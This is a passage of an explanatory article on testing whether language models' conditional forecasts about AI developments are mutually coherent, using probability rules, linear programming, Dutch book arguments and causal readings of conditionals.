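# Testing the coherence of AI-generated conditional forecasts with cross-impact methods

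## Forecasts about interacting AI developments and how models are asked for them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give a probability for almost any future event a user describes. Some users ask about AI itself, including when systems will reach a given ability, whether governments will restrict them, and how likely one such development is if another occurs. Answers to the last kind of question are conditional forecasts. Scenarios and risk estimates combine several of these, so the forecasts must be consistent with one another. Human experts' forecasts can also be inconsistent, and since the 1960s forecasters have used a family of methods called cross-impact analysis to check and correct judgements about events that affect one another.

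Much of the interest in asking models for forecasts comes from their lower cost. According to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a team of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, charges thousands of dollars and needs weeks. When Alexander tried a commercial AI forecaster for a July 2026 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, it answered a question about the common cold in five minutes for $8. The gap widens when events interact, because they can combine in so many ways. Ten yes/no events have 1,024 possible combinations, far too many to put to a human panel, but a model can be asked about them all for a higher fee. Three startups (FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic) already offer conditional forecasts as a feature. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents ordinary forecasts from the same three companies alongside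 those of human experts.

### Marginal, conditional and joint forecasts

Suppose that in 100 working days it rains on 40, and the train is late on 10 of those rainy days. The marginal forecast for rain, the probability with nothing else assumed, is P(rain) = 0.40. The joint forecast, the probability that both things happen, is P(rain and late) = 0.10. The conditional forecast, the probability that the train is late if it rains, is P(late|rain) = 10/40 = 0.25. Swapping the two events can change the conditional probability. If the train is late on 20 of the 100 days, then P(rain|late) = 10/20 = 0.50.

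Researchers often compare probabilities in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1 and log-odds of 1.39, while 0.50 has log-odds of zero and 0.20 has −1.39. The scale magnifies differences between probabilities near 0 and 1. Going from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the chance of an event and raises the log-odds by 0.70, whereas going from 0.50 to 0.51 raises them by only 0.04. *Latent Coherence* (2026) reports an average gap between two sets of one model's answers of 0.08 log-odds, or about 1.5 percentage points.

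A forecaster is calibrated if events occur about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 70 percent of the events given a probability of 0.70 occur. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) gives the example of a 90 percent forecast of rain, which scores 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it does not. Answering 50 percent to every question gives a score of 0.25.

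A forecaster can be well calibrated without being very informative. One who gives 0.30 to each of ten events, three of which then happen, is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21, but has not distinguished those three from the other seven. Good forecasts also need resolution, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that do occur. One of the prompts in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) instructs the model to aim for both calibration and resolution.

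### Five answers about two events

A small example with invented numbers will serve throughout. Let A be the event that by 2032 AI systems do most AI research. Let B be the event that by 2032 a binding international limit is in force on training runs, the large computations that produce new models. (A real forecasting question would have to fix what counts as "most" and as "binding".) A model, asked about these events, states:

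- P(A) = 0.30
- P(B) = 0.20
- P(B|A) = 0.50
- P(A|B) = 0.60
- P(B|not A) = 0.15

Each answer is easy to defend by itself. Automated AI research might alarm governments into an agreement, which would make B more likely given A. Governments would also have more reason to sign one if AI had become that capable, which would make A more likely given B. But all five answers can be right at once only if the set is coherent, meaning that at least one probability distribution could produce every number in it.

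### Getting a probability out of a model

The simplest method is to ask the model for a number. Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for people and for bots, uses one prompt for all of its in-house bots. The prompt tells the model that it is a professional forecaster in a job interview and supplies the question, some background, the exact resolution criteria, a summary of recent news and the date. The model must first write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and one short scenario each for No and for Yes, then give a probability between 0 and 100 percent. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) uses a prompt that requires a number "UNDER ALL CIRCUMSTANCES" and tells a model that cannot answer to use the base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. A model given such instructions will produce a figure for P(B|A) whether or not it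 has much evidence for one.

Another method reads a probability from the model's computations instead of asking the model to state one. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A researcher can ask a yes/no question, read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", and rescale them to add up to 1. If "Yes" has 0.54 and "No" has 0.18, the rescaled probability of "Yes" is 0.75. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses this method with models that answer directly, but asks for stated probabilities from reasoning models, which write out their working first. That working has usually settled the answer before the model gives it, so the token probability reveals little of any earlier doubt.

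A researcher can also ask the same yes/no question in many fresh runs and count the answers. If 30 of 100 runs answer "Yes", the estimated probability is 0.30, with a sampling error of about 0.05. Token probabilities approximate these frequencies, as *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) explains, so the two methods give much the same estimate. Not every developer lets users see token probabilities. When that study appeared, Google's Gemini provided none, and ChatGPT provided them only for the five most likely tokens.

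Token probabilities and repeated sampling both estimate how often a model would say "Yes", which can differ greatly from the probability it would state. A model that judged a treaty to have a 30 percent chance in every run could sensibly answer "No" each time, giving a "Yes" count of zero. Work on opinion surveys shows a similar effect. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) cites earlier findings that token probabilities concentrate on a few answers far more than real people's opinions do, and that distributions stated in words perform better. On a set of hard science problems, *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar overall patterns with both methods, but more scatter and a moderate offset in the token probabilities. A researcher who measured P(A) by one method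 and P(B|A) by another could therefore mistake a difference between methods for a conflict between judgements.

Stated numbers have faults too. Models often state too much confidence in their answers, according to research reviewed in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), but they can also state too little. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), models that were shown current market prices mostly gave less extreme probabilities than the market did to outcomes that came true. Stated numbers are still suitable for testing whether answers fit together. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) used them partly because the alternatives were infeasible at the scale of the study, and partly because it judged stated distributions sufficient for examining whether answers were reproducible and structurally consistent.

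Whether the questions share a conversation also matters. If a model has already written that P(A) is 0.30, that figure is part of its input when it is asked for P(B|A), and it can choose the later answer to match. Separate-session elicitation prevents this by putting each question in a fresh session. Lu did this even with repeats of a single question, averaging five independent calls to reduce noise. One conversation is the natural choice for drafting a scenario, but separate sessions are a cleaner test of whether a model's judgements agree, because answers given in a shared conversation also reflect the model's skill at arithmetic.

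### How AI forecasters compare with the best people

On questions that resolve within months, the best AI systems and the best human forecasters are now too close in accuracy to tell apart. The most direct evidence comes from Metaculus, where people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters (the "Pros") and the ten strongest bots shared 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus compares the two teams with a score that is zero when they are equally accurate and negative when the Pros do better. The bot team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a score of −0.26 for the summer season, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). The best individual forecasters are still human. Pros took the top four places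 in the summer and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

ForecastBench, a benchmark of regularly renewed questions, supports the same conclusion, but with weaker evidence. The paper that introduced it, *ForecastBench* (2024), found that expert forecasters beat the best language model. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explains that the newest models and the original superforecasters have no questions in common, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to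 relying on the 2024 human predictions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and has an interest in the matter, but the institute concedes that the comparison grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

A different weakness affects the part of ForecastBench that draws on prediction markets and similar platforms, where entrants receive the current market price with each question. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that, by August 2026, 442 forecasters had done worse than the price they were given and none had beaten it, after adjusting for the number of forecasters tested. A system can thus score well by staying near a figure that other people have worked out, but no such figure exists for most conditional questions about AI in 2032.

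### Why this record says little about long-range AI questions

The questions in these contests are mostly short-term and unconditional. In Lu's study, the average gap between forecast and resolution was 38 days. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year before his November 2026 article and found that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them. The experts he consulted believed that the systems still trailed top superforecasters on such questions, and would not guess how they compared with an average smart person. de Neufville (2026) works with Preseen and is impressed by AI forecasters, but he notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that they sometimes fail to apply probability correctly.

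Human forecasters have also set a poor standard on AI. Sempere (2023) argued in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions, and the last 18 months have given that view some support. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most among the groups Todd (2026) compared in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, within the year. Todd notes that in September, OpenAI published an AI solution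 to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations. Most forecasters did correctly expect little effect on employment or GDP by now. Still, a system that only matches superforecasters on AI questions may share their tendency to underestimate progress.

For his July post, Alexander asked two AI forecasters a question similar to Event B. It concerned the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave 1 percent and Preseen 2.2 percent, a gap of 0.8 in log-odds. Alexander, who hopes for such a treaty, set both answers aside because these systems have not proved themselves on this kind of question. He may be right to do so, but their record on elections and quarterly sales figures cannot show whether their treaty forecasts are reliable.

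Waiting for the outcomes would not help much either, because the five forecasts about A and B run to 2032 and some of them will never resolve. If A does not happen, P(B|A) cannot be scored, and prediction markets that offer such questions have to refund the stakes. By the model's own figures, the probability of this is 0.70. The probability that B does not happen, which would leave P(A|B) unscored, is 0.80. P(B|A) and P(B|not A) cannot both be scored, because only one of the two conditions can come true. Even if A does happen, the forecast P(B|A) = 0.50 will get a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not B happens.

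A test that needs no outcomes is therefore appealing. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), for instance, calculates how much a bettor could be certain of winning against a model's stated odds. The calculation uses only the forecasts, so anyone can apply it to questions about 2032 as soon as a model answers them.

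## When a set of conditional forecasts fits a single probability distribution

A few lines of arithmetic show that the five answers about automated AI research (A) and a binding limit on training runs (B) are incoherent. Larger sets need a more general test, because forecasts can pass every check on pairs of events and still not fit a single probability distribution.

### The rules for two events

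The product rule turns a marginal and a conditional forecast into a joint one:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

The probability of both the rain and the late train is 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10. Either event can serve as the condition, so P(B) × P(A|B) must equal P(A) × P(B|A). The model's answers give 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 starting from A but 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 starting from B.

Setting the two products equal and dividing by P(B) gives Bayes' rule:

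P(A|B) = P(A) × P(B|A) / P(B)

The right-hand side is 0.15/0.20 = 0.75, but the model said 0.60. This is the same conflict in another form.

The law of total probability divides the ways B can happen into those with A and those without:

P(B) = P(A) × P(B|A) + P(not A) × P(B|not A)

Here that comes to 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.255, while the model's direct answer for P(B) was 0.20.

Marginal forecasts also limit a conditional forecast by themselves. Two events cannot both happen more often than the rarer one does, so P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B). If P(A) and P(B) add up to more than 1, the events must overlap by at least the excess. Dividing these limits by P(A) gives the range for the conditional:

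max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) / P(A) ≤ P(B|A) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)) / P(A)

For the running example, the range is 0 to 0.67, and the stated 0.50 is well inside it. The model's other two conditionals also pass this check. The check is more useful for likely events. If P(A) were 0.90 and P(B) were 0.80, P(B|A) would have to be between 0.78 and 0.89, so an answer of 0.70 would be incoherent with them.

None of these rules shows which answer is wrong. Three numbers can fix a distribution over two yes/no events, so we can keep different sets of three answers from the model and recalculate the other two. Keeping P(A), P(B|A) and P(B|not A) changes P(B) to 0.255 and P(A|B) to 0.59. The new P(A|B) is close to the stated 0.60, which suggests that P(B) is the mistake. Keeping P(A), P(B) and P(B|A) instead changes P(A|B) to 0.75 and P(B|not A) to 0.07. Both sets are coherent, so choosing between them requires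 evidence about AI research and treaties.

People make the same kind of error. In *Improving the Consistency of Conditional Probability Assessments for Forecasting and Decision Making*, Moskowitz and Sarin (1983) found that, in several controlled settings, people's conditional forecasts often violated the rules of probability. Giving people a joint probability table to work with significantly reduced the number of violations. For two events, the table has one cell for each combination of outcomes, and any conditional forecasts calculated from the same completed table must be consistent with each other.

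### Three events that agree only in pairs

Suppose a model forecasts which company will have the top-ranked AI system at the end of 2027. Ties are possible but rare. Let X, Y and Z be the events that companies A, B and C, respectively, are ranked first, alone or in a tie. The model gives each event a probability of 0.50, but a probability of 0.10 conditional on either one of the other two.

The forecasts for any two of these events are coherent. For X and Y, the joint probability is 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05, whether calculated from X or from Y. The remaining possibilities are X alone (0.45), Y alone (0.45) and neither (0.05), and the four probabilities add up to 1. The same holds for the other two pairs.

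Three companies cannot each have a 0.50 chance of being ranked first if each pair has only a 0.05 chance of sharing first place. The marginals add up to 1.50, but this counts every two-way tie twice. Subtracting the three joint probabilities of 0.05 leaves 1.35. A three-way tie is counted three times and subtracted three times, so including it could only raise the total. The chance that at least one of the companies is ranked first would therefore be at least 1.35, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

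This limits what a collection of small checks can establish. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tested models against ten conditions, including the product rule, the law of total probability and the bounds on a joint forecast, and applied each to a small group of related questions. Such checks are easy to run and interpret, and they catch many errors. But the answers about X, Y and Z would pass every one of the ten that applies to them.

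### A test for any number of events

The general test looks for a distribution that fits all the forecasts at once. It starts from the complete scenarios, each of which specifies for every event whether it occurs. Two events have four. Call their unknown probabilities w1 (both A and B), w2 (A only), w3 (B only) and w4 (neither). Each of the model's forecasts then becomes an equation:

- P(A) = 0.30 becomes w1 + w2 = 0.30
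- P(B) = 0.20 becomes w1 + w3 = 0.20
- P(B|A) = 0.50 becomes w1 − 0.50(w1 + w2) = 0
- P(A|B) = 0.60 becomes w1 − 0.60(w1 + w3) = 0
- P(B|not A) = 0.15 becomes w3 − 0.15(w3 + w4) = 0

The four unknowns must also add up to 1, and none may be negative. The equations for P(A) and P(B|A) give w1 = 0.15, but those for P(B) and P(A|B) give w1 = 0.12, so the equations have no solution.

The equations for conditional forecasts take this form because it makes them linear, meaning that the unknowns are only added together or multiplied by fixed numbers. A conditional forecast P(B|A) = q sets the ratio of two unknown quantities, P(A and B)/P(A) = q, and multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the linear equation P(A and B) − qP(A) = 0. A linear program, a standard calculation in operations research, can then either find values that satisfy all the constraints or establish that none exist.

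A set of conditional forecasts that fits a single probability distribution meets every requirement of the probability axioms for those questions. As Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*, no further test of the same answers could then show that the model is incoherent. New questions could still reveal incoherence. A researcher who asked only about X and Y would find the forecasts coherent, and would discover the problem only after adding Z.

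The number of scenarios is the main obstacle. A linear program's running time grows at a manageable rate with the number of scenarios, but each new yes/no event doubles that number, so 20 events produce more than a million. Logical relations between events can rule out some scenarios. If one event is a treaty by 2030 and another is a treaty by 2032, no scenario can include the first without the second. The researcher has to list these relations correctly, because omitting one can hide a contradiction, and including a false one can make consistent forecasts look contradictory.

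Contradictory conditional forecasts can fit a single distribution if it gives their condition zero probability. When P(A) is zero, the equation P(A and B) − qP(A) = 0 holds for every q. Suppose a model gives 0.70 to B if A happens and also 0.70 to not-B if A happens, and nobody asks it for P(A). A distribution that makes A impossible satisfies both equations, so the two forecasts are coherent under the definition in Nau (1981), *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability*. *Probability Semantics for Aristotelian Syllogisms* (Pfeifer and Sanfilippo, 2020) uses a stricter definition, under which they are incoherent. It requires every subset of the forecasts to fit a distribution that gives probability only to scenarios in which at least one of that subset's conditions holds. For most forecasting questions it is simpler to ask the model for P(A) as well. If its answer is above zero, no distribution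 fits all three forecasts.

The same method can show what a model's existing answers imply about a question it has not yet answered. A coherent set of forecasts usually fits many distributions, and a linear program can find the lowest and highest values they give to a further forecast. De Finetti called this result the fundamental theorem of probability. In the example of the three companies, suppose the model has given its three marginals of 0.50 and its answers of 0.10 for P(Y|X) and P(Z|X), but not P(Z|Y). The probability that company X is not ranked first is 0.50. Within that 0.50, Y and Z each have probability 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45, so they overlap by at least 0.45 + 0.45 − 0.50 = 0.40. P(Z|Y) must therefore be at least 0.40/0.50 = 0.80, and the model's answer of 0.10 in the original example is far too low.

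### De Finetti's theorem

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti approached coherence through betting. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of p offers to buy or sell, at a price of p, a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. A bettor can then choose any combination of tickets, in any quantity, including fractions. For a conditional forecast P(B|A) = q, the ticket costs q and pays 1 if A and B both happen, but nothing if A happens without B. If A does not happen, the bet is off and the buyer gets q back.

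A set of forecasts is coherent if and only if no combination of bets at the stated prices is certain to lose the forecaster money. Such a combination is called a Dutch book, and the theorem goes back to *La prévision* (de Finetti, 1937).

One half of the theorem is easy to prove. If some distribution produces all the forecasts, every ticket costs its average payout under that distribution, including the refund on conditional tickets. Any combination of purchases and sales then has an average profit of zero, so it cannot make a profit in every scenario. The proof in the other direction is geometric. Each complete scenario gives a list of the profit or loss on one ticket of each kind at the stated prices, and this list can be treated as a point in space. The averages of these points under all possible distributions form a solid shape without dents. If no distribution fits the forecasts, the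 point for zero profit on every ticket lies outside this shape. A flat surface can then separate the point from the shape, and the slope of the surface gives the quantities of each ticket to buy or sell. Nau proves the theorem this way for conditional bets and shows that the search for a distribution and the search for a winning set of bets are dual linear programs, so a failed test also supplies the bets that expose the conflict.

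In the running example, a bettor can exploit the two values for P(A and B) with four transactions:

- buy one ticket on A given B, for 0.60
- buy 0.6 of a ticket on B, for 0.12
- sell one ticket on B given A, for 0.50
- sell 0.5 of a ticket on A, for 0.15

Together, the two purchases work like a single ticket on "A and B" bought for 0.12. They cost 0.72 and pay 1.60 if both events happen, so the bettor gains 0.88. If B happens without A, the ticket on A given B is worthless and the part-ticket on B pays 0.60, so the bettor loses 0.12. If B does not happen, the bettor gets back the 0.60 and again loses 0.12. Similarly, the two sales work like a single ticket on "A and B" sold for 0.15. The bettor has bought and sold the same thing at different prices, and keeps the difference of 0.03 in all four scenarios.

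Textbooks usually define P(B|A) as the ratio P(A and B)/P(A), which makes the product rule true by definition. De Finetti and Nau instead define P(B|A) as the price of a bet on B that is called off if A does not occur. They then derive the product rule from the requirement that nobody can make a guaranteed profit.

### Arbitrage profit

A profit of 0.03 means little by itself, because the bettor could double it by doubling every bet. *Dutch Books for Language Models* therefore limits the total stake to 1, counting each ticket at the amount it could pay, whether the bettor buys or sells it. The arbitrage profit is the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee within this limit, and it is zero when the forecasts are coherent. In one of the paper's examples, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a share's return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the next range, and 0.8167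 that it would fall in either. The first two probabilities add up to 0.0334 less than the third. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each range and sells a third of a ticket on the two combined is certain to gain a third of that difference, or 0.0111.

Suppose the model directly gives a joint probability of 0.05 for each pair of the three companies. The bettor sells a ticket on each of the three single events and buys a ticket on each of the three pairs. The sales bring in 1.50 and the purchases cost 0.15, so the bettor starts with 1.35. The bettor's final total depends on how many of the three companies are ranked first.

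| Companies ranked first | Bettor pays on single events | Bettor receives on pairs | Final profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.35 |

The bettor makes at least 0.35 on six tickets, which is 0.35/6, or about 0.058 per unit staked.

No other combination of bets can guarantee more, because the arbitrage profit equals the smallest number d for which some coherent set of forecasts is within d of every stated forecast. If that set's probabilities were the true ones, every ticket would be mispriced by at most d, and a bettor with a total stake of 1 would make an average profit of at most d. A guaranteed profit cannot be larger than the average profit, so no Dutch book can guarantee more than d.

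For the three companies, lowering each single forecast by 0.058, to 0.442, and raising each joint forecast by 0.058, to 0.108, gives a coherent set. These numbers fit a distribution in which each company is alone in first place with probability 0.225 and each pair ties with probability 0.108. The six probabilities add up to 1, apart from rounding. The largest correction is 0.35/6, and the bets above earn the same amount, so neither can be improved. An appendix to *Dutch Books for Language Models* proves that the smallest possible value of the largest correction equals the most such bets can earn, for any set of events.

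A bet on B given A is called off if A doesn't happen, so an error in P(B|A) is worth less to a bettor when A is unlikely. The measure therefore multiplies the error by P(A). For the five answers about A and B, the arbitrage profit is 0.055/3.35, or about 0.016. The bettor earns it from the conflict between 0.255 and 0.20, without using the forecast P(A|B). The closest coherent set by this measure has P(A) = 0.284, P(B) = 0.216, P(B|A) = 0.442, P(A|B) = 0.579 and P(B|not A) = 0.127. P(B|A) moves by 0.058, much more than 0.016, because P(A) is only 0.284.

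The arbitrage profit therefore depends on how a researcher enters the questions. Entering the model's answers about the three companies as conditional forecasts of 0.10 instead of joint forecasts of 0.05 raises the profit from 0.058 to 0.061 (0.35/5.7). Extra forecasts can also raise the profit but never lower it, since the bettor can ignore them. Two models' scores are comparable only if both models answered the same questions in the same form.

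### Why incoherence might be a fault

De Finetti's theorem is a piece of mathematics, and it does not by itself say that anyone should be coherent. That conclusion needs the Dutch book argument, which Frank Ramsey sketched in 1926 and philosophers have debated since. Drawing on the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, it has four premises:

1. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of p should regard p as a fair price for a ticket on it, for both buying and selling.
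2. If each bet in a set is fair, the whole set is fair.
3. If the forecasts are incoherent, some set of bets at these prices is certain to lose the forecaster money. If they are coherent, no such set exists.
4. It is irrational to regard as fair a set of bets that is certain to lose.

It follows that a rational forecaster's probabilities are coherent. Premise 3 is the theorem, so the dispute is about the other three.

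Premise 1 already contains part of the conclusion, because a forecaster who will both buy and sell at p is treating the chance that the event does not happen as 1 − p. Premise 2 can fail when money is tight. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone with four dollars who needs two for the bus might accept either of two bets that cost two dollars each, but would not accept both and risk having to walk home. Small stakes reduce this problem, though Ramsey noted that people may not bother with bets that are too small.

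A more basic objection is that forecasters need not bet. Anyone who fears a Dutch book can decline the bets, and most people will never meet a bettor clever enough to construct one. Malinsky reports in *Hypothesis Testing, “Dutch Book” Arguments, and Risk* that the argument has rarely persuaded scientists outside the Bayesian school to change their statistical methods, partly because they consider gambling theorems irrelevant to their work. The philosopher Alan Hájek adds that incoherence can be profitable. Reversing every bet in a Dutch book gives a "Czech book", in which the incoherent forecaster is certain to win. Hájek responds by having the forecaster accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Coherent forecasters can then also accept sets of bets that guarantee a gain, so incoherence has no advantage to offset its risk.

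Defenders of the argument mostly reply that a Dutch book illustrates an inconsistency, in which a person has valued the same thing twice and reached different answers. Ramsey wrote that the choices of someone who broke the laws of probability would depend on how the options were described, and he mentioned the cunning bettor only in passing. Christensen (1996) tried to remove betting behaviour from the argument, and argued that incoherent beliefs are defective because they justify as fair a set of bets that cannot be fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that beliefs justify bets only in combination with preferences, so the defect may not lie in the beliefs alone. Another reply, de Finetti's second argument, uses no bets. As Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane describe it in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, it penalises forecasts for their squared errors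 and arrives at the same definition of coherence.

Ramsey's reading suits language models best. A chatbot has no money to lose, and nobody can trade against the forecasts in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. But people do use a chatbot's answers, and may combine them in different ways. A scenario writer who asks for P(A) and P(B|A) will calculate a 0.15 chance of both automated research and a treaty. A colleague who asks the same model for P(B) and P(A|B) will calculate 0.12. The difference comes entirely from which questions they asked, so the set of answers is defective even if nobody bets on it.

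Incoherence may still be a minor fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a small certain loss can be preferable to the risk of a large one, and a forecaster with limited time may do better to study the evidence than to remove every inconsistency. Rounding to the nearest percentage point can also make coherent forecasts incoherent. It moves a forecast by up to 0.005, so by the result above it can create an arbitrage profit of up to 0.005 from marginal and joint forecasts. This is a good reason to measure the degree of incoherence. *Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) does so by dividing the certain loss by the amount invested in the bets.

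An inconsistency can be harmful even when the arbitrage profit is low. Suppose a model gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.002 under one description and 0.010 under an equivalent one. A bettor who buys at the lower price and sells at the higher makes 0.008 on a total stake of 2, for an arbitrage profit of 0.004. Rounding alone can cause a larger profit than that, but a risk estimate based on the second answer would be five times as high as one based on the first.

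## What "given that" can mean in a conditional forecast

The tests for coherence assume that every P(B|A) answers the same kind of question. In ordinary English, "How likely is a limit on training runs, given that AI systems do most AI research?" can mean three different things:

- **Evidential:** we learn that AI systems do most AI research, and nothing else. How likely is a limit?
- **Interventional:** something brings about automated research, whatever would otherwise have happened. How likely is a limit then?
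- **Time-ordered:** automated research arrives first. How likely is a limit to follow?

Bayes' rule and the law of total probability, as applied so far, hold for the evidential reading. De Finetti's called-off bets have this reading too, since a ticket on B given A pays out whenever both events happen, for whatever reason. A model that answers in one of the other senses can break both rules without making a mistake. (The same ambiguity led to a long dispute over what the numbers in a cross-impact analysis mean.)

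In the late train example, P(late) = 0.20 and P(rain|late) = 0.50. A passenger who makes the train late by pulling the emergency brake does not change the weather, so the chance of rain stays at 0.40. Researchers who study causation write this as P(rain|do(late)) = 0.40, where "do" marks an event that someone or something imposes from outside. If rain delays trains and nothing else links the two, P(late|do(rain)) is still 0.25. Bayes' rule would require 0.40 × 0.25 to equal 0.20 × 0.40, but the products are 0.10 and 0.08, even though both "do" probabilities are correct.

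### The battery example

One test item in *Latent Coherence*, a study of seven language models, describes 500 batteries in a laboratory. Technicians chose whether to charge each battery slowly or fast, and only the production line affected both their choice and how well the battery lasted.

| Production line | Charging | Kept over 80% of capacity | Did not | Share that did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
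| Older | Slow | 22 | 86 | 0.204 |
| Older | Fast | 20 | 93 | 0.177 |
| Newer | Slow | 182 | 51 | 0.781 |
| Newer | Fast | 31 | 15 | 0.674 |

Of the 341 slow-charged batteries, 204 kept their capacity, which is a share of 0.598. This is the evidential answer. But 68 percent of the slow-charged batteries came from the newer line, compared with 56 percent of all the batteries, and the newer line's batteries lasted much better under either kind of charging. To find out what would happen if the technicians charged every battery slowly, we have to weight the two lines by their shares of all 500:

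P(kept|do(slow)) = 0.442 × 0.204 + 0.558 × 0.781 = 0.526

This is the back-door formula. For a background factor Z with possible states z, it is

P(B|do(A)) = Σ P(z) × P(B|A, z)

where Σ means adding up over all the states. The evidential P(B|A) is the same sum with P(z|A) in place of P(z), because learning A also tells us something about Z. The formula is valid if Z accounts for every common cause of A and B, and A does not itself affect Z. For fast charging, it raises the figure from 0.321 to 0.454. The apparent advantage of slow charging therefore shrinks from 0.28 to 0.07.

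The study asked each model for the interventional probability and, in separate sessions, for the parts of the back-door formula. Across five such items and both kinds of charging, only two of the 70 answers differed noticeably from the value implied by the parts the same model had given. Both concerned another set of 300 batteries. DeepSeek V4-Pro gave 0.6735 for slow charging, where the right answer was 0.605, and GLM 5.3 gave 0.375 for fast charging, where the right answer was 0.275. Each wrong answer was exactly the observed rate, and both models had every part of the formula right, so they had evidently answered the evidential question instead.

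Two slips in 70 is a good record, but these questions were unusually clear. They included a full table of counts and a statement that only the production line mattered, and they were about slow charging "regardless of whether it came from the older production line". Questions about AI policy rarely have any of these features.

### A common cause of automated research and a training limit

Fast AI progress could play the part of the production line in the running example. It would make automated AI research (A) more likely, and it might also frighten governments into a binding limit on training runs (B). Suppose a model believes the following, where neither event affects the other:

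- Fast progress has a probability of 0.25. If it happens, A has a probability of 0.72 and B of 0.78.
- Otherwise, A has a probability of 0.16 and B of 0.08.

These beliefs give P(A) = 0.30, P(B) = 0.255, P(B|A) = 0.50 and P(B|not A) = 0.15, a set of values that is one of the coherent repairs of the model's original answers. Learning that A happens raises the probability of fast progress from 0.25 to 0.60, which in turn raises the probability of a limit from 0.255 to 0.50. Bringing A about by some route other than fast progress would leave the probability of a limit at 0.255.

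Suppose the model reads the question about B given A as interventional and answers 0.255, but reads the question about B given not-A as evidential and answers 0.15. The law of total probability then gives 0.30 × 0.255 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.18 for P(B), while the model's direct answer is 0.255. A researcher would record a gap of 0.43 in log-odds, although every answer follows correctly from the same beliefs. Forecasting both branches in one run, as FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes, makes it easier to keep to one reading but gives up the advantage of eliciting the forecasts in separate sessions.

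Interventional answers must still meet some requirements. The probabilities of B and not-B under the same intervention must add up to 1. P(B|do(A)) also has limits that apply even if the common causes are unknown. Where A would have happened anyway, bringing it about should change nothing, so P(B|do(A)) must be at least P(A and B), or 0.15. The cases where A would not have happened have a total probability of 0.70, so they can raise P(B|do(A)) to at most 0.85. An answer above 0.85 would therefore conflict with the model's other probability estimates under either reading.

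The difference can be large. For FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, an employee asked Claude Opus 5 for the probability of an AI-caused event with more than $1 billion in damages. The model gave 62 percent if the United States legislated a pause in frontier AI training before the end of 2026, and 8 percent if it did not. It gave the pause itself a probability of only 1.5 percent. The model's rationale was that Congress would act so quickly only after a severe shock, which would probably also bring heavy damages. The rationale was not that a pause would cause a disaster. The employee considered this a good conditional forecast, and it is, but it would badly mislead a legislator who read it as the effect of voting for a pause.

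Comparing a conditional forecast with the present can also exaggerate the condition's effect. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked experts about a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050 in that scenario, but they attributed only about half of the fall to AI.

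### When the order of events matters

P(B|A) = 0.50 covers every case where both events happen by 2032, including cases where the limit comes first. A scenario writer who asks what will follow automated research probably wants to exclude those cases.

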